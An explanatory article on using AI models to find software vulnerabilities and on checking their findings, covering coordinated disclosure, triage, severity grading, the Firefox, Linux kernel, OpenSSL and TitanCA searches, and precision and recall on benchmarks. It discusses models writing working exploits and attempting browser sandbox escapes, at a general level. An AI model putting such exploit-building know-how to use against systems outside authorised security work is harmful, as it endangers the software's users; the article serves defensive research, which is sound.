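# Using AI models to find security flaws, and checking the findings before reporting them

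## What counts as a security flaw, and how one is reported

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read, change or break things that the software should protect. Companies, governments and independent researchers have searched for such mistakes for decades, hoping to fix them before criminals find them. Recently they have also begun using language models that can read and write code, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, which find more possible flaws than people can check. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of possible flaws that its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The tally for the year up to November 2, 2026 was 37,966, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376.

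A candidate finding is a flaw that a model has claimed but nobody has checked. Some candidates are real and dangerous, and some are false positives, which turn out not to be what the model claimed. Many others are real but harmless or already known. Sorting candidates takes skilled people a lot of time and depends on a few distinctions that security people take for granted but newcomers usually don't know.

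### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is any behaviour of a program that its developers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone do harm that the software should prevent.

Suppose a small weather program sets aside memory for a 100-letter city name and never checks the name's length. A user who types 5,000 letters into the search box crashes the program. This is a bug that should be fixed, but it only affects the person typing, who can restart the program. If the same check is missing from the code that reads forecasts from a server on the internet, whoever controls the server can send an overlong name to every user. If the extra letters land in the part of memory that controls the program, the sender may be able to run commands on all those computers. The programmer made the same mistake in both cases, but the second is a vulnerability because a stranger can trigger it and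 gain something by doing so.

If a server can crash the program but do nothing worse, whether that counts as a security flaw depends on the project. The maintainers of a software project are the people responsible for it, who receive the reports and make the fixes. Those of curl, a popular tool for fetching data from servers, will usually not accept such a crash as a security problem, because a hostile server can already ruin a transfer by stalling or by sending enormous amounts of data. In an operating system, a crash can be serious. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw through which an attacker could crash any machine that runs the OpenBSD operating system and answers network connections, and calls it the most critical vulnerability that Anthropic's model had found in OpenBSD.

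A project can settle such cases in advance by publishing a threat model, a statement of which attackers and misuse it defends against. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have written a detailed one. They promise, for instance, that by default an ordinary user cannot read another user's memory or bring the machine down. They do not count an administrator's use of existing powers as a vulnerability. They also exclude faults that only a fake USB device can trigger, and damage from a maliciously crafted disk image, since attaching a disk image already requires special privileges. They still want to hear about these problems but treat them as regular bugs.

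According to *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel developers' instructions for reporters, most bugs that reach the security team are regular bugs that reporters mistook for security flaws because they did not know the threat model. In *Documentation*, a proposed change to the kernel's manual, Tarreau (2026) argued for a clearer line between the two because automated tools find bugs in random parts of the kernel, and people then report them as security problems although most are regular bugs.

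Two broad kinds of vulnerability matter most for what follows. The first is the memory-safety error, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not be using at that moment, such as the bytes past the end of a buffer or a block it has already freed. Languages such as C and C++ leave it to the programmer to prevent these errors, and an attacker who controls the data written to the wrong place can sometimes take over the program.

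A program with a logic error runs as written and its memory stays intact, but the code is wrong for its purpose, usually because a check is missing or tests the wrong thing. One logic error on Anthropic's published list, in the chat software Rocket.Chat, let an attacker skip the login and gain an administrator's permissions.

### From discovery to public advisory

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the life of a vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A finder discovers the flaw and a reporter, very often the same person, writes it up. The software's maker checks the report and prepares a fix. A coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has long acted as a go-between for finders and software makers, may step in, mostly when several companies share the problem or a maker does not answer.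 Finally, whoever runs the software has to install the fix themselves.

A flaw should be reported privately, because a public report would reveal it to attackers before a fix exists. Reports to curl go through HackerOne, a website for this purpose, where only a handful of trusted people can read them. The kernel's developers want reports emailed to the maintainers of the affected part. Telling the maintainers first, and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay, is called coordinated disclosure. Carlini and colleagues set themselves a limit of 90 days plus 45 after the report, while the kernel's developers will hold back a finished fix for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by the American cybersecurity agency and partner agencies in several countries, warns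 that long delays don't necessarily reduce risk, because malicious people may find the same flaw on their own.

Some projects and companies pay for valid reports, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. Others, curl among them, pay nothing.

The next step is triage, the first assessment of whether a report is real, new and serious. At curl, a member of the security team first confirms that a human has seen the report. The team then investigates and either accepts the report or explains why not. CISA and its partners recommend that software makers reply to the reporter within a set time, such as two to three business days, and keep them updated afterwards.

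If the flaw is real, somebody has to grade its severity, meaning how much harm it can do. The usual grades are low, medium, high and critical. At curl, a low flaw is truly hard or unlikely to exploit. A medium one is easier to trigger but usually needs something else to go wrong before it becomes serious. A high one is serious in itself and not hard to exploit. The curl team reserves critical for a flaw that lets a remote attacker take over the system in a common setup, without logging in or any action by the user. These grades are judgements, and people can differ on them. Many organisations also use CVSS, a scoring system that turns a flaw's properties into a number. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, on the US government's vulnerability database, explains how its staff add such scores to published flaws that lack one. The curl team considers CVSS broken and refuses to use it, so a flaw's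 finder and the project may grade it differently.

How the maintainers fix a flaw depends on its grade. For low and medium flaws, curl's team asks the reporter to move to the public issue tracker, where anyone can help. The team keeps high and critical flaws private, fixing them in a closed copy of the code. It merges the fix into the public version no more than 48 hours before the release, because anyone who reads the change can work out the flaw.

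A confirmed vulnerability usually gets a CVE, a public identifier that lets everyone be sure they are talking about the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme with US government sponsorship and authorises software makers, projects and others to assign the numbers. The curl project assigns its own. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, who can read data, who can alter it, and whether the system keeps running). Behaviour with no security impact should not get a number. A CVE is not final, because a software maker can dispute it. A real flaw may also have no CVE, since maintainers sometimes ship a fix without announcing it.

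The last document is the advisory, a public notice that describes the problem, the affected versions and what users should do. The curl project publishes the advisory with the release that contains the fix.

The people who handle security reports for open-source software are mostly volunteers, and since 2025 they have also had to cope with a flood of AI-written reports. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, 60% of maintainers described themselves as unpaid hobbyists (Help Net Security, *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*). A model can write a report in a minute, but Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that each report takes two to eight hours of unbudgeted time (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026).

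### How people searched before

In a manual audit, the oldest method, an expert reads the code, usually starting where outsiders can feed data in, and asks at each step what the programmer assumed and whether an attacker could break that assumption. Good auditors understand what the code is for, so they can spot a missing permission check even when it causes no visible malfunction. But they are scarce and reading is slow, so most code never gets a proper audit.

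Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They may search for risky patterns or trace whether outside data can reach a dangerous operation without passing a check. They can process millions of lines quickly, but because they only approximate what the program does, they tend to produce long lists of warnings about situations that can never arise, and a person has to review them.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Security researchers have fed millions of randomly generated video files to FFmpeg, a video-decoding library used by many services, while watching for crashes. They commonly add a checking tool such as AddressSanitizer, which halts the program when it catches an illegal memory access, so they also find memory errors that wouldn't otherwise cause a crash. An advantage of fuzzing is that each failure comes with the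 input that caused it. Ordinary fuzzing misses most logic errors, such as letting the wrong person log in, because they don't make the program crash.

A fuzzer also can't determine what a failure means for security. Carlini and colleagues give an example from November 2024, when Syzkaller, a fuzzer for the Linux kernel, hit a flaw (since fixed) and labelled it an improper read, because the checking tool flags only the first bad access. The kernel then wrote to the same wrong position in memory, and an improper write is much more useful to an attacker than an improper read.

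### How a model searches

Carlini and colleagues outline Anthropic's method. They put the program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and give the model a short instruction to look for a vulnerability. The model reads the code, as an auditor would, and forms a suspicion about where it might be flawed. Then, like a fuzzer, it runs the program to get evidence, adding diagnostic output or using a debugger where that helps test the suspicion. It repeats this as often as necessary. It finishes by either saying that it found nothing or writing a report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the flaw.

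The model first ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that interprets raw data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, so that they don't all find the same bugs. A final copy judges whether each reported bug is real and interesting. People then triage the results, and professional reviewers validate the most severe ones before anything goes to a maintainer.

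A proof of concept, also called a reproducer, is an input, script or test that makes the claimed fault occur on someone else's machine. It is the important part of a report because without it, the reader has only the model's claim to rely on.

A model can read some code, suspect a flaw and write a report without making a reproducer to test the suspicion. The report will look much the same as a tested one, with file names, a confident explanation and a severity grade. The kernel's developers tell people who use AI tools to test the reproducer thoroughly, and to doubt the whole report if the reproducer fails or the tool cannot make one. CNCF, a foundation that hosts many open-source projects, adds in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that a model may refuse to write a working exploit, in which case the person has to write it.

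### Four questions for a finding

A confirmation rate is the share of checked findings that people judged to be real. It is hard to interpret without knowing who judged them and whether "real" meant a bug or a vulnerability. Anthropic counts a finding as valid when an outside security firm has confirmed it, even if someone had already reported it, and even if it falls outside the project's threat model and the maintainer will probably never fix it. A maintainer who counted only vulnerabilities worth an advisory would get a lower rate from the same findings.

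A finding is worth a maintainer's time only if the flaw exists, matters for security, is new, and is something the project can act on.

Showing that a flaw exists requires running something. The kernel's developers say that an issue nobody can reproduce is by definition not a security bug. That definition is a little too strict, because some real flaws depend on rare timing, but few rules are better for deciding what to report.

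Whether the flaw matters for security depends on the project's threat model and on what an attacker would gain, as with the weather program.

It is easy to forget to check whether a flaw is new, and a model that examines an old copy of the code will find flaws that have since been fixed. A significant share of the reports that reach the kernel's developers concern bugs they have already fixed. Even an unfixed flaw may already be known to others, because the kernel's security team has found that several researchers tend to find the same bug with AI at about the same time, often on the same day. The team therefore tells reporters to treat any such bug as public from the start, but to withhold the reproducer until a maintainer asks for it.

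To act on a report, a project needs to know the exact version and the conditions under which the fault appears, and the flaw must be in something the project still maintains. The curl team closes low- and medium-severity reports without action if they concern only releases more than three years old. The project also needs a sender who can answer questions, because maintainers nearly always have some. The kernel's developers warn that they may abandon a report if its sender can't discuss it. They may therefore drop a real vulnerability because someone pasted in a model's text without understanding it.

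## What models have found in real code, and how quickly

### Firefox, from February to November 2026

The fullest public record of a search with models is for Mozilla's Firefox browser, because both the searchers and the maintainers have written about the search. Firefox is also a hard target, since browsers constantly run untrusted code and people have been reviewing and fuzzing Firefox for more than two decades.

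In late 2025 Anthropic's researchers wanted a harder test for their models, so they collected old Firefox vulnerabilities to see whether Claude could reproduce them. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a high share, but the researchers didn't fully trust the result because the model might have seen some of those flaws in its training data. They therefore asked it to find unreported flaws in the current version of the browser (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*).

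The researchers began with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. After 20 minutes the model reported a use-after-free, a memory-safety error in which a program uses memory it has already freed. One researcher reproduced the fault on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, and two colleagues then did the same. They sent Mozilla a description of the flaw and a proposed fix, which Claude had written and they had checked. Meanwhile, the model produced fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the browser.

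The researchers were still working through those crashes when Mozilla contacted them. After some discussion, Mozilla encouraged them to send all the crashes in bulk without validating each one first, even those they doubted mattered for security. Few projects would make that offer, and it moved part of the checking from Anthropic's staff to Mozilla's.

The search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files in two weeks and led to 112 reports. Mozilla judged 22 of them to be vulnerabilities, 14 of high severity, and gave each of the 22 a CVE. It counted the other 90 as ordinary bugs and soon fixed most of those too. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes these 90 as mostly crashes and logic errors. Mozilla therefore confirmed all 112 reports as bugs, and 20% of them as vulnerabilities.

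Ben Asher and colleagues point out that 14 high-severity flaws is almost a fifth of the number Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. They also say that 22 vulnerabilities is more than anyone reported in any single month of that year. The monthly comparison depends on what one counts, since Mozilla's own chart shows 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025. The figures probably differ because Mozilla used to group the flaws its own staff found under a single CVE, so there were fewer CVEs than bugs.

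Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* acknowledges that AI-assisted reports have a mixed record and have burdened open-source projects with false positives. Mozilla could accept these reports in bulk because they came with minimal test cases, cut down to little more than what triggers the fault, which let engineers verify each report quickly. Engineers began landing fixes within hours. Some of the less serious findings were assertion failures, where one of the program's internal checks fails, and fuzzers find plenty of those. But the model also found classes of logic errors that fuzzing had not uncovered.

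In February 2026, Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. When Anthropic's researchers asked it to turn the reported flaws into working attacks, several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 produced two. Both worked only in a test set-up without the sandbox, the layer that confines each website's code to a process with few permissions.

Mozilla then built its own search system, described in its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Its engineers had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and point out flaws, but false positives made this impractical at scale. In the new system, the model writes and runs a test case for each suspected flaw and drops any it cannot reproduce. Mozilla built this on its existing fuzzing infrastructure and ran many temporary virtual machines at once, each searching a single file.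 Other parts of the system remove duplicates, track the bugs, and help people triage them and ship fixes. Those parts are specific to Firefox, and the engineers needed many rounds of adjustment with the colleagues handling the incoming bugs.

Mozilla started with Opus 4.6 and later switched to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had given to selected organisations. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, including those 271 and another 41 that outsiders had reported. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos Preview (fixed in releases other than 150), other models, and older techniques such as fuzzing.

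Mozilla rates a flaw "high" based on the kind of fault, when it shows a symptom such as a use-after-free under AddressSanitizer. Its staff assume that somebody could exploit the flaw with enough effort. They generally don't build an exploit to check, because they would rather spend the time finding and fixing more flaws. A single high-rated flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser, since the attacker still has to escape the sandbox.

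Mozilla normally keeps bug reports private for months after a fix, but it made a sample of twelve public, which it admits it chose somewhat arbitrarily. One flaw had been in the code for XSLT, an old language for transforming documents, for 20 years. Another had been in the code for the `<legend>` element, which labels a group of form fields, for 15 years. A third appeared only in tables with more than 65,535 rows, and fuzzers had missed it for years although the test case is tiny. Several were sandbox escapes, which are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing. One flaw depended on whether the privileged part of the browser should trust an image sent by a less privileged part, which a fuzzer cannot judge.

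Mozilla was as interested in the logs of the model's failed attempts as in the flaws it found. In recent years, human researchers had escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in its privileged process, and Mozilla had responded by freezing those objects by default. The model tried the same route many times and failed. Those failures are useful evidence for a maintainer deciding whether to fix bugs one by one or change the design.

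Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and later searches found more. OpenAI announced in November that its model GPT-6 Cyber had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox (The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026)). Mozilla rated them high-severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), and the reports came with reproducible tests. OpenAI also showed that 30 known issues were worse than people had thought.

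### Other searches

Google's agent Big Sleep, a joint project of the company's Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind, found a memory-safety error in the database engine SQLite in the autumn of 2024. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) describes how the team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes that the changes had left in place. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before the flawed code reached an official release. The team then tried to rediscover the flaw by fuzzing, which did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. This comparison is small and concerns a flaw that the agent was already known to have found, but it is one of the few cases where anyone ran the older method on the same target. In August 2025 Google announced 20 more flaws from Big Sleep, in FFmpeg, the image software ImageMagick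 and other programs. The agent had found and reproduced each one without help, and a human expert reviewed each report before Google sent it.

AISLE, a security startup, searched OpenSSL, the encryption library used for a large share of the internet's secure connections. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project fixed 12 vulnerabilities in one release and credited AISLE with all 12, rating one high severity, one moderate and ten low. The OpenSSL developers decided which findings deserved a CVE, which is a strict test. The count can't be used to calculate a confirmation rate, because it excludes any candidates that AISLE or the developers rejected.

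A project in Singapore discloses more about how it discards candidate findings. *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Singapore Management University built with GovTech, the government's technology agency. By March 2026 the system had analysed code from over 127,000 GitHub repositories and found 203 vulnerabilities that the affected projects' developers confirmed and fixed. Of these, 118 had CVEs. About a third (35%) were rated critical. These flaws were far more severe overall than those found in OpenSSL, I would guess because many ordinary repositories contain code that nobody has ever audited.

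TitanCA examines changes as developers submit them, one function (a small self-contained piece of a program) at a time. First, the Matcher compares the function with a database of functions known to be vulnerable and uses a language model to check whether any resemblance is more than superficial. If it is, the Matcher flags the function immediately; otherwise the function goes to the Filter, a model trained by contrasting sound explanations of flaws with plausible but misleading ones. The Filter scores its own confidence for each function and discards those with scores below a threshold.

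The remaining findings go to the Inspector, a mock trial in which one agent argues that the code is vulnerable and another defends it as its author would. A moderator summarises the exchange and a review board gives the verdict. For use within an organisation, the team adds the Adapter, which retrains the models on that organisation's past false positives. None of these stages runs the code.

Only the Filter has error figures. In a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions, setting its threshold carefully cut the share of harmless functions it wrongly flagged from 28% to 20%, and it still caught more than 77% of the vulnerable ones. This share stayed at 20% when harmless functions outnumbered vulnerable ones ten to one.

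Given 1,100 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, a filter with these rates would flag 77 of the vulnerable functions and 200 of the harmless ones, so only 28% of its alarms would be right. Vulnerable functions are much rarer than one in eleven in real code, so the share would be even lower. This is why the compute-heavy mock trial has to follow. The team's first attempt, a single model trained to do the whole job, produced an unmanageable number of false positives, and an early version that ran the trial alongside the Filter instead of after it wasted a lot of computing. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many candidates entered and left each stage, so the 203 confirmed flaws can only be compared with the number of repositories, at roughly one flaw per 600 repositories.

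OpenAI has worked on the largest scale. SQ Magazine reported that OpenAI's product Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million commits (recorded changes to code) in over 30,000 codebases by June 2026. That figure doesn't show how many flaws were real. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) gives more informative results, from a joint effort with the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm's engineers worked full-time with OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects, identified hundreds of security issues and got dozens of fixes merged. They also reported many false positives, and they reviewed every issue by hand before any maintainer saw it.

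The newest large count is for the Linux kernel. By June, OpenAI's models had produced 24 working exploits for local privilege escalation, which gives someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it. By November, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, a single run had validated 948 such vulnerabilities and written patches for them. Bot Mutiny reports that the model reproduced 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities in total and built working exploits for 948 of them. OpenAI validated these results with its own pipeline. A working exploit is strong evidence that a flaw is real, stronger than a crash, but the kernel's maintainers may still find that some of the flaws were already known.

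### Faster than a manual audit?

Models clearly help with the shortage of good auditors. How much time they save depends on which time one measures.

People cite the 20 minutes it took to find the first Firefox flaw. It shows that a search can succeed on its first afternoon, even on well-tested code. But it is a weak comparison with human auditors, because nobody timed a person on the same engine and one quick find doesn't show how long the next will take. While three researchers checked that flaw, fifty more crashes accumulated.

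The advantage is much clearer in findings per week. The February search yielded 11 confirmed vulnerabilities a week and covered roughly 600 files per working day, more than any human team could read carefully. OpenAI reports finding more than ten exploitable flaws in Apple's Safari browser in about a week of focused work. Its researchers also reported five in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome, three of which were found and fixed within days of a developer introducing them. Finding flaws this early may matter most in the long run, since a flaw fixed within days does less damage than one that remains for 15 years. Searchers reach these rates by running many copies of a model at once, which a company can't do with its human auditors.

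The cost of finding a flaw should include every run in the search, because nobody can tell in advance which one will succeed. The run in which Carlini and colleagues found the OpenBSD crash described earlier cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. OpenAI's Linux search cost $1.2 million in model usage charges, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 vulnerabilities. If the same run produced all 1,724 reproduced flaws, the cost was about $700 for each of those. Neither figure includes salaries, pipeline development or the maintainers' time.

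I think most of the supposed speed is lost to the human work that follows a search. At Christopher Robinson's estimate of two to eight hours per report, the 112 Firefox reports would take about 220 to 900 hours, or 6 to 22 weeks for one person, after a search that took two weeks. Mozilla's real figure was probably near the lower end because of the test cases. Fixing takes longer still. Over 100 people contributed code to the spring effort, and others did the triage, testing and release work. Anyone planning a search should therefore budget mainly for the people who will deal with the results.

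Skilled engineers at Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a complete fuzzing set-up, with dozens of entry points into the code, in less than a day. They estimate that this would have taken at least several weeks by hand. They also got results within days from a method that feeds the same input to several implementations of one protocol and looks for differences, which used to take weeks or months. I find these estimates believable because the engineers know how long such jobs take, but no second team did the work by hand for comparison.

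*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested people and AI agents on the same task. The researchers hired ten professionals to attack a live university network of about 8,000 machines, with permission. They ran seven AI agents on the same network, including ARTEMIS, which they designed. The professionals each worked for at least ten hours, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's run.

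ARTEMIS placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, and the researchers judged 9 of them (82%) valid. Most of the professionals beat the existing agents in the study. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, against $60 for a professional. It had the advantage of working through the network systematically and attacking several machines at once, but it produced more false positives than the people did and struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface.

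This is good evidence that an agent can compete with professionals on equal hours, and its models are now a year old. This result is only indirect evidence about code audits, because a penetration test looks for ways into running systems, often through outdated software or careless configuration, while an auditor reads source code for mistakes that nobody has noticed. Ten people on one network is also a small sample. I know of no published trial that gave auditors and a model the same unfamiliar code, number of hours and judge.

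### Better models or bigger budgets?

If most of the gain came from spending, a project could get it with a cheaper model. Epoch AI, an independent research group, reviewed the public evidence on this in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The group found a clear jump in building exploits, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of about fifteen benchmarks. It could not say how large the practical gain was in finding flaws.

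The best models already scored close to the maximum on every public benchmark for discovery, so the reviewers looked at published vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners. But Anthropic had also promised those partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much extra searching.

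AISLE has claimed that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and produced four false positives. The maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview did better than those earlier tools. Epoch AI's reviewers conclude that the improvement in discovery is mostly fewer false positives and better judgement of severity, which could still matter a great deal because it saves human time.

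They also quote the partners' claims, including one by the security company Palo Alto Networks that models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. The reviewers warn that organisations with free credits are not neutral. I would give the Palo Alto Networks claim very little weight, since no trial supports it.

I think the Firefox record is somewhat more favourable to the new model than the review allows. Mozilla was already running its pipeline with Opus 4.6, and its security fixes had risen to 60 or 70 a month in February and March. After it switched to Mythos Preview, they jumped to 423 in April, and only about 37 of those came from other models. The easier flaws should have been gone by then. But Mozilla hasn't published what it spent on each model, so a bigger search could explain part of the jump.

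In newer evidence from OpenAI, Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 Linux flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 with the same research set-up. Only the model changed, so the model evidently matters. But the count combines finding flaws with exploiting them, and Epoch AI's reviewers had already seen a leap in exploitation.

I have not seen a direct reply to the review. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer video on Mythos had been criticized as alarmist, discussed the same dispute in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and put himself at "50/50".

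### What the counts leave out

The number of flaws a search finds doesn't show how many it missed. OpenAI found 81 flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had spent most of a year searching with strong models. Some may be in code written since the spring, but it would be surprising if all of them were, and the next model will probably find more. CVE counts don't show how many flaws remain either, and Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that these counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. In April Mozilla listed 316 bugs under three CVEs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, so its totals will rise even if the browser gets no worse.

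Unsuccessful searches mostly go unpublished. A team that spends a month on its own code and finds nothing has little reason to write about it, and a company selling a model has even less. Mozilla's notes on the escape route that failed are a rare exception. The published campaigns also had unusual help from Anthropic's or OpenAI's researchers, Trail of Bits, or a browser team with years of fuzzing infrastructure. A small project that copies the method without that help will probably find fewer flaws per hour of its own time, although its code may well contain more of them if it has never been audited.

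At $60 an hour, the $1.2 million that OpenAI spent on Linux would pay for 20,000 hours of work by human auditors, or about ten people for a year. They would almost certainly find far fewer than 948 vulnerabilities, though they might find different ones, and nobody has tested this.

Mozilla's engineers, who have spent years studying the work of top security researchers, say in *The zero-days are numbered* that they haven't seen the models find any bug that an elite human couldn't have found. In May, for example, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that OpenAI's staff had come across while testing GPT-5.5. The fix came two days before Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers attack fully updated software for prizes. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, presumably because they had been relying on the same flaw.

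## How models do on code whose flaws are already known

A search of live code doesn't show how many flaws it missed, so *SoK*, a November survey of the field (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), rates systems only on the share of their results that hold up. To count both missed flaws and false reports, researchers need code whose flaws they already know, such as a version from just before a fix or a program with planted flaws.

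Recall is the share of the real flaws that a model finds. Precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real. Neither means much alone, since a model that reports every function as flawed has perfect recall, and one that correctly reports only a single obvious flaw has perfect precision. A confirmation rate estimates precision on live code.

### Why a low error rate still produces mostly false alarms

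Suppose a program has 10 flawed functions among 10,000, a much lower rate than in the TitanCA example, and a model reads each function once. It flags 9 of the 10 flawed functions, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 sound ones, which makes about 500 false alarms. Only 9 of its roughly 509 claims are right, a precision of 1.8%.

In general, if *b* is the share of functions that are flawed, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound functions that the model flags, then

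precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When flaws are rare, precision is close to *rb*/*f*, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall. Finding the tenth flaw would raise precision to only 2.0%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 3.5%. For at least half of its claims to be right, the model could flag at most 9 of the 9,990 sound functions, fewer than one in a thousand.

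Models that only read code are far from that. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 150 functions. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the sound functions. The researchers were promoting their own security model, which wrongly flagged 9.7%. About 90% of its flags were correct, but flawed functions were about as common as sound ones in that test. In the 10,000-function program, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 970 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the model's flags would be correct.

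Now suppose the model must supply a reproducer with every claim. Say it manages this for 7 of the 9 real flaws, and also produces a crash for 2 of the 500 false alarms, perhaps because the test calls the function in a way the program never would. That leaves 9 claims, 7 of them right, so precision rises to 78% and recall falls to 70%. At two hours per report, the low end of Christopher Robinson's estimate, checking the claims would take 18 hours instead of about 1,000.

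The weak point is the number of false alarms that get through. If 10 got through instead of 2, precision would be 41%. The requirement also rules out two real flaws here, and it would rule out more in code where most flaws are logic errors.

### Telling a flawed function from its repaired version

A stricter test of code reading shows the model a flawed function and, separately, the same function after its developers fixed it. The model gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested 68 models this way. Seven of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, took six sets of pairs and judged both versions correctly in only 6% to 25% of pairs.

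Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, which is better than 65 of the 68 models. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because guessing would also get 25% of the pairs backwards. On the largest set, Opus 4.8 got 18% of the pairs right and 2% backwards, and gave both versions the same answer in the other 80%. When it gave the two versions different answers, it was usually correct. For 37 of the models, right and backwards answers were about equally common, so these models showed no detectable ability to distinguish the repaired code from the flawed code.

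GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of the pairs in that set. It still had the highest or joint highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on five of the six sets. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that F1 on single functions mostly measures how readily a model labels code vulnerable. Choosing a model by that score would tend to favor the one that flags the most code.

Two problems with these tests help explain the models' poor results. Many labels in such collections are wrong because researchers marked functions as flawed if a security fix changed them. Earlier work that Cichoń and Dmitruk cite put the share of inaccurate labels at 20% to 71%. Also, a function is often dangerous only because of how other code calls it, which a model cannot see when it is given only that function.

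These explanations probably don't account for all of the models' errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of models as code auditors, found that the models almost never misread what the code in front of them did, so their errors were in judgement. Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six smaller models. It ranked the flawed version above the repaired one in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% to 57% for the models' own answers. The activations evidently contained some information about the repair that the models didn't use in their answers.

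### Sorting another tool's alarms

Models can also review alarms raised by static analysis tools. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested this first on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs written to test such tools. About half are vulnerable. At least one of four tools raised an alarm on 1,303 of the 1,325 harmless programs, or 98.3%. Models then investigated each alarm as agents, which can open files and take several steps before answering. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in a framework called SWE-agent, left false alarms on only 6.3% of the harmless programs.

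Real projects were harder. Xiong and Zhang drew 50 alarms at random from 3,426 that the tool CodeQL had raised on real Java code. Xiong judged nearly all of them by hand and counted 31 as false. Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent dismissed 18 of the 28 false alarms on which it gave an answer, along with 5 of the 19 real ones. GPT-5, in another framework, dismissed 28 of 30 false alarms but also 12 of 18 real ones. DeepSeek's model in the same framework dismissed no real alarms and only 12 of the 31 false ones. A filter's score for removing false alarms therefore means little without the number of real flaws it dismissed.

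The third test used 50 alarms on C and C++ code from projects whose developers had fixed the flaws 10 to 12 months after Sonnet 4's training data ended. In these tests, an alarm counted as real if it described the code accurately. Some of the rules concern things like unused code, so not every real alarm was a vulnerability. Two raters agreed on 43 of the alarms and settled the rest by discussion. The same combination dismissed 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed 1 of 28 real ones. With a single prompt and no way to explore the code, Sonnet 4 dismissed only 8 of the 22 false alarms. Most of the gain came from moving between files and taking several steps.

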